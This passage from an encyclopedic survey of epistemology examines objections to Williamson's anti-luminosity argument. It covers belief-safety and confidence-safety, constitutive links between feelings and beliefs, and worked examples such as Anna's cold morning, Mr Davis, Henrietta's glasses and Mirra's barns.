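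Srinivasan bases her principle on what she regards as an empirical fact about creatures like us: if we believe something in one situation, we have some disposition to believe it in any very similar situation. If you look at a jar of 1,000 marbles, you might believe, without knowing the number, that it contains a lot of marbles. If you do, you will also be disposed to believe this of a similar jar of 999 marbles, seen from the same distance and in the same light. You may not form that belief, perhaps because you are distracted or in a contrary mood, but you could easily have formed it.

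A defender of luminosity who accepts belief-safety must now claim that as soon as Anna stops feeling cold, she loses both the belief that she feels cold and the disposition to believe it. Srinivasan finds this implausible for creatures like us.

The inference that someone disposed to believe something could easily believe it is less secure than the marble example suggests. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. Srinivasan acknowledges that a person who knows about the illusion may keep some disposition to believe that the lines differ, yet suppress it so well that they form the belief in no nearby case. She sets such cases aside as unusual, which seems fair, since Anna has no independent information that would give her reason to distrust her inclination to judge that she still feels cold. Larrauri Pertierra reports that Vanrie criticised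 models of this kind in 2020 because some of their components are insufficiently motivated. In response, Larrauri Pertierra defends a related account and argues that people who reject it must either equate beliefs with dispositions to believe or hold that the two are unrelated. Larrauri Pertierra claims that beliefs can become safe too easily on both views.

Srinivasan prefers her premise about dispositions to Williamson's claim that our powers of discrimination are limited. His claim suggests that we learn about our feelings by something like inner perception, which many defenders of luminosity deny. Discrimination may also be the wrong ability to consider, since a person may easily hear the difference between French and German without being able to tell which is French. Similarly, Anna might be able to tell two sensations apart without being able to tell that only one is a feeling of cold.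 Srinivasan's premise directly concerns Anna's belief that she feels cold, and is compatible with different accounts of how she comes to have it.

Berker anticipated a principle like Srinivasan's and objected to the result of applying it repeatedly. If there is a possible case in which Anna feels slightly warmer than in a₆ and believes that she feels cold, then presumably there is another in which she feels slightly warmer still and believes the same. Eventually we reach a case in which someone feels as if she were at the centre of the sun, yet believes that she feels cold. Berker doubts that a being whose beliefs matched her experiences so poorly is possible.

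The principle does not strictly yield this result by itself, because it starts from cases in the actual morning, and we would need further principles that start from merely possible cases. But Srinivasan is willing to accept that such a person is possible. Small differences add up over many steps, so her situation would be very unlike Anna's. She might be the victim of prolonged psychological priming, or might hold a philosophical theory that makes her distrust every inclination to judge how she feels. Such remote possibilities threaten ordinary knowledge no more than the possibility of an evil demon does.

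Berker's objection would have little force even if such a person were impossible, because Williamson needs the principle only for the doubtful stretch between Anna's freezing and her being clearly warm. While she is freezing, Margin is true simply because she still feels cold a millisecond later. Once she is clearly warm, it is true because she does not know that she feels cold. Applying the principle repeatedly across the doubtful stretch leads to someone who feels comfortable and mistakenly believes that she feels slightly cold, which is much easier to imagine.

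The objection does show that Srinivasan assumes at this stage that feeling cold does not partly consist in believing that one feels cold. If it does, even the first step may be impossible. For that case, she turns to confidence-safety, which concerns degrees of confidence rather than outright belief.

### Beliefs that are untrue but not false

Vogel accepts that knowledge requires a form of safety but thinks that belief-safety is too strong. He proposes a weaker condition, "moderate reliability", on which a person knows that something is so only if it is not *false* in any similar case in which they believe it. This differs from belief-safety only if some beliefs are neither true nor false.

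In the version of the eleven cases with a gap at a₇ and a₈, if Anna could easily believe in a₇ that she feels cold, belief-safety rules out her knowing in a₆ that she feels cold. Vogel's condition does not, because the belief in a₇ would not be false. Only a belief in a₉ or later would be false, and those cases may be too different from a₆ to matter. Anna could then know that she feels cold whenever this is true, as luminosity requires.

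Vogel used the umpire example to make this condition attractive, but the condition does not explain his own verdict about the urn of red and borderline red chips. He agrees that the belief that the chip would be red was not knowledge, even though it could not have been false.

Srinivasan adds two examples that do not involve borderline cases. In one, you point at a tollbooth and think "that's a tollbooth", but you have taken a drug that could easily have made you hallucinate one. If you had been hallucinating, "that" would have referred to nothing, and your thought would arguably have been neither true nor false. Still, it seems you do not know that you are pointing at a tollbooth. In the other, Jack correctly believes that whatever Jill says next will be false, but she could easily have said "whatever Jack believes is true". That would have led to a version of the liar paradox, in which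 his belief would not have been true, though it is not obvious that it would have been false. Again, it seems Jack does not know that what Jill says next will be false.

Vogel could limit his condition to gaps that come from vagueness, which would handle the tollbooth and Jack cases but not the chip case. His condition can protect only states with vague boundaries. Srinivasan's sharply bounded state, having at least 100 units of some feeling, leaves no gap, so a nearby mistaken belief that one is in it is simply false. For that state, Vogel's condition has the same consequences as belief-safety.

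### Alleged cases of unsafe knowledge

Other critics deny that knowledge has to be safe at all. Rohrbaugh and Neta, in *Luminosity and the safety of knowledge*, offered counterexamples to safety, as did Juan Comesaña, Earl Conee, and Brueckner and Fiocco. According to Berker, they all try to describe two very similar cases, where a person knows something in one and falsely believes it in the other.

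Comesaña's example is the best known. Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he hires Judy to stand at a crossroads and send guests down the left road. He does not want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she will give him the usual directions and then telephone Andy, who will move the party to Adam's house. Juan almost dresses up as Michael but decides against it. Judy sends him left, and he seems to know that the party is down the left road. Yet if he had worn the costume, Judy would have given him the same directions and he would have formed the same belief, but Andy would have moved the party.

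Berker agrees with Williamson that none of these examples is convincing. In each pair of cases, he says, either it is unclear that the person has knowledge in the first case, or it is unclear that the second case is similar enough to the first. He adds that many of the examples also fail once we require the two beliefs to have similar bases, especially if a belief's basis can depend on facts the person is unaware of. The party example might fail in this way. Judy gives most guests honest directions, but the directions she gives Michael are part of a plan to mislead him. Juan could not tell these apart, but they might still be different bases for belief.

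*Sosa's Safety Needs Supplementing, Not Saving* (2018) also denies that the party is a counterexample, at least to the version of safety that Ernest Sosa proposed in 2002. The paper argues that a true belief can meet Sosa's condition without being knowledge. This does not affect the argument about Anna, which uses safety only as a requirement for knowledge.

Even if Comesaña is right, it doesn't follow that Anna knows in a₆ that she feels cold. Juan would have been wrong only because of an odd arrangement between other people, and there is nothing wrong with the way he forms his belief. Anna would be wrong because her beliefs about her feelings are too coarse to track small changes in them. Someone could therefore hold that knowledge is compatible with a nearby error of Juan's kind but not with one of Anna's.

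*Beware of Safety* criticises safety more radically, without relying on counterexamples. It argues that a concern for safety would not be an epistemic concern in any recognisable sense, so epistemologists have no reason to care about it. Anyone who accepts this needs another explanation of why the pessimist does not know that his ticket will lose. Goldstein and Waxman (2020), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, argue that luminosity fails even without a safety premise. If they are right, giving up safety would not be enough to rescue luminosity.

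### Which cases count as similar

Whether a belief is safe depends on what happens in "sufficiently similar" cases, but nobody has said exactly which cases those are. Reliabilists face the same difficulty, known as the *generality problem*. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types, some more reliable than others, and it is unclear which type matters. Williamson does not try to solve this problem. He thinks no definition of similarity will settle hard cases in advance, and that our judgements about which cases are similar enough depend in part on our judgements about who has knowledge.

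Stewart Cohen argued in 2010 that this makes the defence of Margin circular. To apply safety to Anna, we must first judge that a₇ is similar enough to a₆. On Williamson's view, this may require us to judge that if in a₇ she could wrongly believe that she feels cold, she does not know it in a₆. The empirical premise about belief implies that she could believe it in a₇. So we are already judging that she knows it in a₆ only if she feels cold in a₇, which is Margin applied to these two cases.

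Srinivasan concedes that the judgements depend on each other, but replies that the circle is vicious only for someone already willing to deny that the cases are similar. She thinks denying this would be strange, since the cases are a millisecond apart and in both the same subject is attending to almost the same sensation in the same way.

This reply is right that the cases are similar, but Cohen asks whether they are similar in the way that matters for knowledge. Judgements about other subjects can help answer this. Suppose Anna dips her hand into a bath and judges that the water is warmer than 38 degrees, and it is warmer by a ten-thousandth of a degree. Few people would say that she knows this, and the obvious reason is that she would have made the same judgement if the water had been very slightly cooler. We count the cooler bath as a similar case without first having a view about luminosity.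 If we treat Anna's sensations as we treat the bathwater, we get Margin without presupposing it.

A defender of luminosity can still reply that sensations are not like bathwater. Srinivasan notes one version of this reply, on which Anna's belief in a₆ is based on her feeling cold, while her belief in b₇ must be based on something else because she does not feel cold then. Srinivasan finds this unconvincing, but Berker used the same move against the counterexamples to safety when he distinguished between bases for belief. If Judy's honest and dishonest directions are different bases for belief, even though Juan cannot tell them apart, then perhaps a feeling of cold and a feeling that just falls short of cold are different bases too. The bath example suggests that they are not, since we do not say that water just above 38 degrees and water just below it give Anna different bases for her judgement.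 To resist the comparison, a defender of luminosity has to explain why a feeling is more closely tied to a belief about it than bathwater is to a belief about its temperature.

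## States that partly consist in being believed

Bathwater can cool by a ten-thousandth of a degree while Anna's belief about it stays the same, because the water and the belief are separate and only her senses link them. Many defenders of luminosity think that a feeling, by contrast, has a *constitutive connection* to the belief that one has it, so that having the feeling partly consists in believing that one has it, or the reverse. If they are right, the feeling cannot end while the belief remains, so the mistake in a₇ that threatened Anna's knowledge in a₆ is impossible.

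### Mr Davis

Weatherson imagines Mr Davis, who feels cold as he reads by his window until the sun comes round and warms him. In Mr Davis, a single brain state is both the feeling of cold and the belief that he feels cold, so he cannot have the feeling without the belief. This differs from the arrangement we might expect, in which one part of the brain produces the feeling and another part monitors the first and forms beliefs about it.

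Suppose Mr Davis goes through the eleven cases. In a₆, the last case in which he feels cold, he believes that he does. In a₇ no part of his brain is in the state of feeling cold, so none is in the state of believing that he feels cold. Weatherson identifies a belief with a part of the brain, so he allows that the old belief may have vanished or become the true belief that Mr Davis does not feel cold. Either way, Mr Davis has no false belief in a₇, so his belief in a₆ passes belief-safety. It fails content-safety, since he does not feel cold in a₇, but Weatherson rejects that reading of safety. Weatherson therefore concludes that Mr Davis plausibly knows in a₆ that he feels cold, which would make Margin false.

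Srinivasan's principle about dispositions does not apply to Mr Davis either. It requires a possible case, similar to a₆, in which he feels exactly as he does in a₇ but still believes that he feels cold. He could have had a differently wired brain, but that possibility is remote, because Weatherson stipulates that his wiring is no accident and that most of his species share it.

Mr Davis's belief is even *sensitive*, meaning that if he did not feel cold, he would not believe that he did. Weatherson thinks Williamson has shown that knowledge does not require sensitivity, which is usually too strong a condition. But to deny that Mr Davis's belief is knowledge, Williamson would need a condition on knowledge that even a sensitive belief can fail to meet.

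On Weatherson's account, Mr Davis can still be wrong about how he feels, because he has two kinds of belief. His *phenomenal beliefs* are his feelings. His *judgmental beliefs* come from a kind of inner perception and can continue after the feeling stops. They can also be complicated, like the belief that he feels cold if and only if it is Monday, whereas phenomenal beliefs are always simple. If Mr Davis has both kinds of belief in a₆, Weatherson grants that the judgmental one may not be knowledge, since Mr Davis could easily still hold it in a₇. The phenomenal one can still be knowledge.

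A problem arises if Mr Davis judges in a₆ that he does *not* feel cold. Weatherson accepts that this judgement may prevent the phenomenal belief from being knowledge, but says that Mr Davis may still be in a position to know that he is cold. That is plausible if he judged carelessly. But if he has attended as closely as he can all morning and still judges wrongly, he has done what he could and does not know, so feeling cold is not luminous for him. To protect luminosity, Weatherson must assume that careful attention would prevent such judgements, which is an assumption about reflection rather than about what feelings are made of.

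One may also object that a feeling is too simple to be a belief, since it has no parts corresponding to "I" and "cold". Weatherson replies that it is an empirical question whether all beliefs are structured like sentences. He adds that the feeling might instead be *part* of the belief. The belief could have the form "I feel φ", where the feeling itself takes the place of φ and serves as its own name, or "I feel thus", where "thus" could not have picked out any other feeling. But if the belief merely describes the feeling, Mr Davis can keep believing the description when it no longer fits.

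Weatherson calls it an open question, both philosophical and scientific, whether people, like Mr Davis, have any states that present themselves in this way, and he thinks we have few at most. Feeling cold might be one. He accepts Williamson's conclusion about knowing where to buy the best Guinness, which is not such a state.

### Berker's weaker condition

Berker argues that a defender of luminosity can block the defence of Margin without identifying feelings with beliefs. The following condition is enough:

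Anyone who has made every effort to settle whether they feel cold will believe that they do only if they really do.

This allows for mistakes by people who are hasty or distracted. But Anna does everything she can to decide whether she feels cold, so if the condition is true, she never believes she feels cold when she does not. Belief-safety then gives no reason to deny that she knows in a₆ that she feels cold.

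Berker argues that Williamson cannot simply assume that the condition is false, though Berker does not try to prove that it is true. As Williamson himself notes, people who think that feeling cold is luminous usually think so because they believe that feelings and beliefs about them are closely tied, at least after reflection. If Williamson assumes that Anna's belief can outlast her feeling, he assumes that these opponents are wrong about the point in dispute. In Berker's terms, Williamson wants to show that people can be out of touch with their own minds at the level of knowledge, but his argument works only if they can already be out of touch at the level of belief.

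The same objection does not apply to claims about the weather. Suppose Anna is outside, trying to tell whether the air is below a certain temperature, and she stops believing that it is at the exact millisecond it no longer is. Berker agrees that this would be a lucky accident, because her sense of temperature is inexact and she could easily have gone on believing it. The same would be true of feelings if introspection worked like an inner eye with limited resolution, but few of Williamson's opponents think it does.

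Berker finds evidence for some connection between experience and belief in a thought experiment that Sosa used to criticise a theory of justification. A man has a perfectly coherent set of beliefs, but demons give him experiences that clash with them. He believes that he has a splitting headache, but he feels no pain. He believes that he sees a black cube of coal, but his visual experience is of a round white snowball. Berker doubts that such a man is possible, and thinks that the best explanation of the impossibility will involve a constitutive connection. He admits that this falls well short of his condition, which has to hold right up to the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold.

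The condition also leaves Williamson two possible replies. First, it prevents Anna's belief from outlasting her feeling, but the belief could still end before the feeling does, which would also defeat luminosity. Second, it covers only people who have done everything they can to decide whether they feel cold. There may be a possible case very like a₆ in which Anna's attention slips for an instant and she believes that she feels cold when she no longer does. A defender of luminosity has to say that this belief has a different basis from her careful one, or that the case is not similar enough to matter.

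### Concepts that contain an experience

In *What It's Like To Have a Cognitive Home*, Duncan concedes much more to Williamson. He is willing to accept Margin and that feeling cold and being in pain are not luminous, but he denies that the argument extends to every non-trivial condition.

His reason is that Anna can think about her sensation in two ways. She can apply a word like "cold" or "red", which we learn from typical examples, and judge that the sensation fits that description. Near the boundary she may judge wrongly. She can also attend to the sensation and think "I feel *this*". Duncan follows David Chalmers and Brie Gertler in holding that she then forms a *direct phenomenal concept*, which contains the sensation itself, much as a paint chart can identify a shade by including a patch of it. Philosophers often call this direct awareness of one's experience *acquaintance*.

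Anna can have her concept, F, only while she has that very sensation, so she can believe that she feels F only when she does. If her sensation changes between a₆ and a₇, then in a₇ she neither feels F nor can believe that she does. The counterpart of Margin for this condition, that if she knows in a₆ that she feels F, she feels F in a₇, is therefore false. She also cannot easily make a similar mistake, such as believing in a₆ that she feels a slightly different sensation, G, because she lacks the concept G without that sensation.

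If Duncan is right, Anna knows in a₆ that she feels F. To work out whether she feels cold, she must also recognise F as a feeling of cold, and Duncan grants that people do this with only fair reliability. Weatherson's suggestion that Mr Davis's belief might have the form "I feel thus" has the same problem, because knowing that one feels thus is not the same as knowing one's feeling under the description "cold".

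Duncan argues that such knowledge is not trivial. "I am experiencing this" can sound like "I am experiencing whatever I am experiencing", which is always true, but "this" refers to one particular sensation, so the condition holds at some times and not at others. He also contrasts Anna with a kidnapped man with a sack over his head, who knows that he is "here" but has no idea where that is. Someone who attends to a sensation, by contrast, grasps what it is like and can rule out, for example, that she feels hot.

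A deeper objection is that this kind of self-knowledge is not a cognitive achievement. Normally, a person who knows something could have got it wrong. If the way Anna forms her concept guarantees that her belief is true, she seems to have discovered nothing, and perhaps she does not "know" it in the ordinary sense. Duncan answers that an omniscient God could not be mistaken about anything, yet not everything God knows would be trivial. He also says that direct knowledge takes work, since a person has to attend carefully to a sensation and could go through life without ever doing so.

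The comparison with God helps less than it seems to, because God's knowledge would include facts that do not depend on God's thinking about them, whereas Anna's thought is true because it contains the sensation it is about. Duncan's point about attention is stronger, but many thoughts take effort to form, and making that effort is not the same as finding out that the thought is true. Mr Davis cannot give this answer, since he gets his phenomenal beliefs simply by having feelings. A defender might instead accept that self-knowledge is not an achievement and exempt it from the safety requirement. That would save luminosity only for a special kind of knowledge, whereas Williamson's claim was about ordinary knowledge.

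Phillips (2024), in *Luminosity and the Phenomenal*, objects that a person whose knowledge consisted partly of the experience itself would have no grasp of what that knowledge entailed or ruled out. He argues that such knowledge at best could not support the rest of what we know, and at worst would not be knowledge at all. Duncan would reply that Anna can rule out that she feels hot. But to do that she has to connect F with the ordinary concept of feeling hot, and Phillips can ask what in her direct knowledge enables her to make the connection. She makes it easily when she is freezing, but then she could have known in the usual way that she felt cold.

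Barz, in *Luminosity Guaranteed*, also relies on direct phenomenal concepts and presupposes a constitutive connection between feeling and belief. He accepts even the stronger safety condition, stated in terms of degrees of confidence, that Williamson uses in his main defence of Margin, but argues that luminosity is still guaranteed. If he is right, Margin must be false for the conditions he has in mind, and we must reject the further assumption that the person could be almost as confident of the same thing in the next case. Direct phenomenal concepts suggest a reason to reject it. The person loses the concept when the sensation ends, and someone who lacks the concept has no confidence, high or low, in a thought that contains it.

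### Judging and deliberating

Jenkins is willing to concede Williamson's conclusion about all ordinary mental *states*. But he denies that judging and deliberating can fade away as a feeling of cold can, so on his view no series like Anna's morning makes the counterpart of Margin plausible for them.

Judging something, in Jenkins's sense, is the event of consciously accepting it as true. When Anna judges that the train is quicker than the bus, things are noticeably different for her a moment later. Under the counterpart of Margin, she could know that she is judging only if she were still judging at that later moment. He compares this with claiming that people can know that they are seeing a flash of light only if they also see it the moment after. Deliberating takes longer, but it consists of a series of such events, so it too begins and ends with a conscious change.

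Showing that the argument does not apply to judging does not establish that judging is luminous, so Jenkins also offers a positive reason to think it is. A person can accept a claim by judging it true, by supposing it for the sake of argument, or by assuming it for practical purposes. Following Matthew Soteriou, Jenkins suggests that Anna's acceptance counts as judging only because she takes herself to be judging. If so, she cannot judge without believing that she is judging, and plausibly she thereby knows that she is. This would lead to an infinite regress if knowing that one is judging required a further judgement, but Jenkins replies that people come to know many things without consciously judging them.

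He then considers how a critic might revive Williamson's argument. Suppose Anna repeatedly judges that the train is quicker, and gradually slips into merely saying so to herself. Each judgement is a separate, noticeable event, but it closely resembles the one before. If at some point she could easily think she was still judging when she was only reciting, her earlier belief that she was judging was unsafe.

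Jenkins doubts that such a mistake is possible. If everything seems to Anna as it does when she judges, and she takes herself to be judging, he sees no reason to deny that she is. Even if she has not come to believe what she says, she may still be judging it, because people can judge something without believing it. Christopher Peacocke describes someone who judges, for good reasons, that foreign degrees are equal in standard to those of her own country, but whose hiring decisions reveal that she does not believe it.

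This reply needs more than the abruptness of mental events. It also relies on the claim that taking oneself to be judging helps to make it true that one is. But a person can be more or less sure of what she is doing, and Anna may gradually lose confidence that she is judging as she drifts into reciting. It is then unclear again whether, in the last case in which she is judging, she knows that she is.

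### Knowing what one believes

De Rizzo asks whether belief itself is luminous. Even if Anna cannot always know whether she feels cold, perhaps she can always know that she *believes* she does. Suppose that her confidence that she feels cold falls until she no longer believes it. De Rizzo argues against the counterpart of Margin for belief, the principle that Anna knows in one case that she believes she feels cold only if she also believes it in the next.

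He starts from theories about how people form beliefs about their own beliefs. According to Gareth Evans, a person who wants to know whether she believes that it is raining considers the weather rather than her own mind. If so, the thinking that settles whether it is raining also settles whether she believes it is. Others propose a closer tie. Shoemaker held that a belief and the belief that one has it share part of their basis in the brain, and Crispin Wright once suggested that, in suitable conditions, what people think they believe determines what they believe.

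De Rizzo turns this common idea into two possible rules. Let C(p) be a person's confidence in p, from 0 to 1, and let Bp be the claim that she believes p.

- *Threshold rule*: for some level c, C(Bp) = 1 if C(p) is at least c, and C(Bp) = 0 otherwise.
- *Matching rule*: C(Bp) = C(p).

Suppose belief requires a confidence of 0.80, and Anna's confidence that she feels cold is 0.80 in a₆ and 0.79 in a₇. On the threshold rule, her confidence that she *believes* she feels cold drops from 1 to 0. To derive the counterpart of Margin, Williamson's side would need a possible case in which her beliefs about feeling cold match those in a₇ but she is almost as confident as in a₆ that she believes she feels cold, and the threshold rule excludes such a case. De Rizzo finds such jumps in confidence natural in cases of recognition, as when a distant figure comes closer and you suddenly realize who it is.

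On the matching rule, her confidence that she believes she feels cold falls only from 0.80 to 0.79, although in a₇ she no longer believes she feels cold. This violates confidence-safety, which forbids almost the same confidence in a falsehood in a similar case. De Rizzo replies that we impose such requirements on people because their powers of discrimination are limited, and that someone who followed the matching rule would have no such limit. He compares her to a device that displays the reading of a thermometer in slowly warming liquid. The device is accurate at each moment, and he doesn't think it is a fault that its previous reading is now out of date.

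The comparison suits the threshold rule better than the matching rule. When the thermometer moves from 20 to 21 degrees, the device stops displaying 20, so it never displays anything false. But in a₇ Anna has lost her belief and is still fairly sure, with a confidence of 0.79, that she has it. De Rizzo acknowledges that nothing in the device obviously corresponds to partial confidence, but this is where the matching rule needs support.

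He also does not claim to have shown that people follow either rule. He cites experiments in which people's confidence in their perceptual decisions varies with the accuracy of those decisions, and treats the correlation as indirect and defeasible support. But a correlation can be strong without being exact, and Williamson needs only a small mismatch near the threshold.

### From belief to knowledge

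Critics may suspect that philosophers adopt constitutive accounts to save luminosity. If the only reason to think that the feeling and the belief end together is that feeling cold would otherwise not be luminous, the account doesn't support luminosity. De Rizzo answers that the theories he uses are meant to explain why people know their own beliefs in a different way from how they know other people's, and usually better. Someone who rejects luminosity has to explain that too. Berker similarly mentions David Papineau and Ned Block, who tied experiences to concepts of them while asking whether consciousness is physical.

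These answers give independent reasons to believe in *some* connection, but none of them requires an exact one. If beliefs about feelings lagged a few milliseconds behind the feelings, people would still know their own minds better than anyone else does, and Sosa's victim of the demons could still be impossible.

Even an exact tie would guarantee only that whenever Anna feels cold, she *believes* that she does. De Rizzo calls a state *bright* if anyone in it is in a position to believe that they are in it. A bright state need not be luminous, and he thinks brightness alone would not explain the authority people seem to have about their own beliefs. Adding that the belief is bound to be true would not be enough, because someone who guesses a sum correctly also believes something that could not have been false, yet does not know it.

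Weatherson can reply that the guesser might easily have guessed another number, whereas Mr Davis could not easily have had a false phenomenal belief. Srinivasan's objection, which De Rizzo quotes, still applies. Suppose Anna stops believing that she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold. In a₇ she may still be *quite confident* that she feels cold, though no longer confident enough to believe it. Her remaining confidence is then misplaced, and a tie between feeling cold and outright belief does not prevent that.

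## Degrees of confidence and abrupt changes of belief

Williamson's main defence of Margin relies on the claim that in a₇ Anna still has some misplaced confidence that she feels cold, even if her feeling of cold and her belief have ended together. In the passage Berker quotes, Williamson concludes that even if Anna was only just confident enough in a₆ to count as believing, her belief consisted of "largely misplaced confidence" and was not knowledge.

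Srinivasan states the requirement behind this argument as *confidence-safety*:

If a person knows in case α that a condition obtains, and her confidence that it obtains is c, then the condition also obtains in every sufficiently similar case where her confidence in it is at most slightly lower than c.

Unlike belief-safety, this also covers cases in which she falls just short of belief.

### Confidence as reliance

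On Williamson's account, a person believes something outright when they are willing to use it as a premise in deciding what to do, and their degree of confidence is the degree to which they rely on it. This differs from the probability they assign to it, which we could measure by the bets they accept.

Goldstein and Waxman adapt an example of Williamson's to show the difference. Billy knows that a bag contains 99 red balls and one black ball. He buys a cheap ticket that pays $1,000 if the ball drawn is black. He thinks it 99 per cent likely that the ball will be red, but if he had relied on the premise that it will be red, he would have thought the ticket worthless. He relies instead on the premise that red is very likely, so his confidence that the ball will be red is close to zero. De Rizzo recounts a more extreme case, also from Williamson. Indira assigns a probability of 1 to the claim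 that an infinite series of coin tosses will include at least one tails, yet she does not believe it outright, since the coin could land heads every time.

It is less clear what it means to rely on a premise to a degree. Goldstein and Waxman define the degree of reliance as the chance that the person relies on the premise in nearby cases. If Anna's confidence that she feels cold is 0.8, then in 80 per cent of nearby cases she takes it for granted that she feels cold when she decides, say, whether to fetch a jumper.

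The distinction matters for the argument because if Anna merely thought in a₇ that she was 79 per cent likely to feel cold, that might be a sensible estimate so close to the boundary. Relying on the premise that she feels cold, when she does not, looks much more like an error.

To get from confidence-safety to Margin, Williamson also needs a premise about how Anna's confidence changes. Berker grants that her confidence in each case is at most slightly lower than in the case before, which he thinks follows from the description of the morning. Srinivasan needs only a possible case, b₇, that is sufficiently similar to a₆ and in which Anna feels exactly as she does in a₇ but is at most slightly less confident that she feels cold than she is in a₆. Margin then follows by the same steps as in Srinivasan's argument from belief-safety. Her premise does not imply that Anna ever has a false *belief*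 about how she feels, so it is compatible with a constitutive connection between feeling cold and believing that one does. It is also not a sorites premise, because many slight drops in confidence can add up to a large one.

Stewart Cohen objected that confidence-safety does not follow from belief-safety unless we assume that a slight drop in confidence never makes the difference between believing and not believing, which is a sorites premise. Srinivasan agrees, but replies that Williamson offers confidence-safety as a plausible requirement in its own right.

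### A subject whose confidence matches her feelings

Berker argues that it is not a genuine requirement. He imagines that we can measure how cold someone feels in units he calls "freezons". At dawn Anna is at 50 units, at noon she is at −50, and her confidence that she feels cold exactly follows her feeling:

confidence = (units + 50) / 100.

Suppose that Anna feels cold at 0 units or above, and that belief requires a confidence of at least 0.5. (Berker's thresholds are 30 units and 0.8, but the values used here make the arithmetic simpler.) Anna then believes that she feels cold when and only when she does.

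Suppose that a confidence counts as "slightly lower" if it is lower by up to 0.01, which corresponds to one unit of feeling, and that cases one unit apart are sufficiently similar. At 0.5 units Anna feels cold and her confidence is 0.505. At −0.5 units she does not feel cold, but her confidence is only slightly lower, at 0.495. By confidence-safety, she does not know at 0.5 units that she feels cold. The same reasoning applies from 0 units up to, but not including, 1 unit.

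| Units | Confidence that she feels cold | Does she believe it? | Does she feel cold? | Can she know it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.600 | Yes | Yes | Confidence-safety allows it |
| 1 | 0.510 | Yes | Yes | Confidence-safety allows it |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0 | 0.500 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −0.5 | 0.495 | No | No | No, since it is not true |

If Anna warms steadily from six o'clock to noon, each unit takes 3.6 minutes, so for the last 3.6 minutes that she feels cold, she has a true belief that she feels cold but doesn't know it. If only drops of up to 0.001 count as slight, this period shrinks to about 22 seconds, but it never disappears.

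Berker finds this verdict absurd, since Anna's beliefs about whether she feels cold "appear to be as reliable as they possibly could be". If someone doubts that belief has a sharp threshold, we can suppose instead that Anna's belief tapers off just as her feeling does. Srinivasan finds the same objection in Hannes Leitgeb, Ramachandran and Cohen. Cohen asks how Anna's confidence in the last case could be misplaced, when she only just feels cold and only just believes it. Ramachandran calls it "daft" to deny that she knows. In the end he does not rely on the objection, because he thinks such a person is too unlike the one in Williamson's story. Srinivasan thinks this is a bad reason to give it up, because if confidence-safety is a requirement on all knowledge, it has to give the right result for unusual people too.

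### The glasses and the barns

Srinivasan replies that a subject like this is not especially reliable. Henry watches empty glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the fraction that is full, and he believes it is at least half full once his confidence reaches 50 per cent. All these beliefs are true. But when a glass is only a fifth full, which is obviously less than half, Henry is still 20 per cent confident that it is at least half full. When it is four-fifths full, he is only 80 per cent confident. Anna has the same fault in Berker's example. At −30 units she is comfortably warm, but still 20 per cent confident that she feels cold.

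Henry's case shows that a person whose confidence matches her feelings could be more reliable. But his faults are most obvious far from the halfway mark, and the dispute is about whether he has knowledge *at* the halfway mark. Berker also grants that an ideally reliable person would be certain that she felt cold until the feeling ended, when her confidence would drop straight to zero, but he replies that someone can fall short of this ideal and still be reliable enough to know. Suppose that Anna's confidence stays close to 1, falls steeply but smoothly around the boundary, and levels out near 0. Because the fall is smooth, there are always two cases close enough together, a nanosecond apart if necessary, between which her feeling of cold ends and her confidence drops only slightly. Confidence-safety therefore implies that she briefly fails to know, however steep the fall is. Berker objects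 that this amounts to requiring perfect reliability, which leads to scepticism.

The charge of scepticism is exaggerated. As Srinivasan points out, confidence-safety allows even Henry to know sometimes that a glass is at least half full. In the numerical example, it allows Anna to know that she feels cold from 50 units down to 1.

Berker also compares Anna to a warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot. No real light changes colour instantly, yet we can build one that we are right to rely on. That is true, but the reason is that we seldom care exactly when the light changes. Someone who had to know whether the room was a millionth of a degree over the limit would be foolish to rely on a light that was halfway between two colours.

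Srinivasan's next example, Henrietta, is much closer to Berker's improved subject. She watches full glasses drain, and believes that a glass is at least half empty once her confidence reaches 80 per cent. Her confidence stays near zero until the glass is almost half empty, rises steeply to 80 per cent just as it becomes half empty, and soon reaches 100 per cent. She is an excellent judge, and all her beliefs that a glass is at least half empty are true. But when the glass is 49 per cent empty, she is already 79 per cent confident that it is at least half empty. Srinivasan argues that this undermines her claim to know, a moment later, that the glass is at least half empty. If Henrietta made several independent decisions at 49 per cent, we should expect her to rely on that false premise in some of them.

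Over a hundred such decisions, Henrietta would rely on the premise about 79 times when the glass is 49 per cent empty and about 80 times when it is half empty. She acts almost identically in the two cases, but only one counts as belief. If so, her perfect record results from where the threshold for belief happens to lie, and is not evidence that she can tell the two cases apart.

Goldstein and Waxman object that a person can be fairly confident of a falsehood without being disposed to rely on it when it is false. On their definition, her confidence depends on what she does across the nearby cases, and she might rely on the premise only in the cases where it is true. The objection could hold for someone whose confidence is just under 50 per cent as she reaches the boundary, if about half of the nearby cases lie on the other side. But it fails for Henrietta, who relies on the premise in 79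 per cent of nearby cases. If the premise is true in only about half of the nearby cases, she relies on a falsehood in at least about 29 per cent of them.

Perhaps the most compelling example, according to Srinivasan, adapts a familiar case for safety. Mirra sees two rows of what look like barns. The nearer row is real and the row behind it is fake. She must be at least 70 per cent confident of something to believe it. She is 70 per cent confident that the nearer row is a row of barns, and believes it, but she is only 69 per cent confident that the other row is too, and does not believe it. We can suppose that her beliefs about such rows are never wrong. Still, Srinivasan finds it "somewhat odd" to say that Mirra knows that the nearer row is a row of barns.

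It does sound odd, but perhaps only because 70 per cent is so low. Someone who relies on a premise only seven times in ten hardly seems to know it, even if there are no fakes nearby. To remove this distraction, suppose that belief requires 99 per cent confidence, and that Mirra is 99 per cent confident about the real barns and 98 per cent about the fakes. It still seems wrong to say that she knows the nearer row is real, because she would treat the fakes as barns nearly every time. The revised example supports confidence-safety better than the original.

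One could accept this verdict about barns and still reject confidence-safety for feelings. Srinivasan acknowledges that if feeling cold consisted only in believing, perhaps after reflection, that one feels cold, the belief would have nothing further to track, and examples based on perception would be irrelevant. But Berker's subject has a feeling with a strength of its own, which her confidence is supposed to match.

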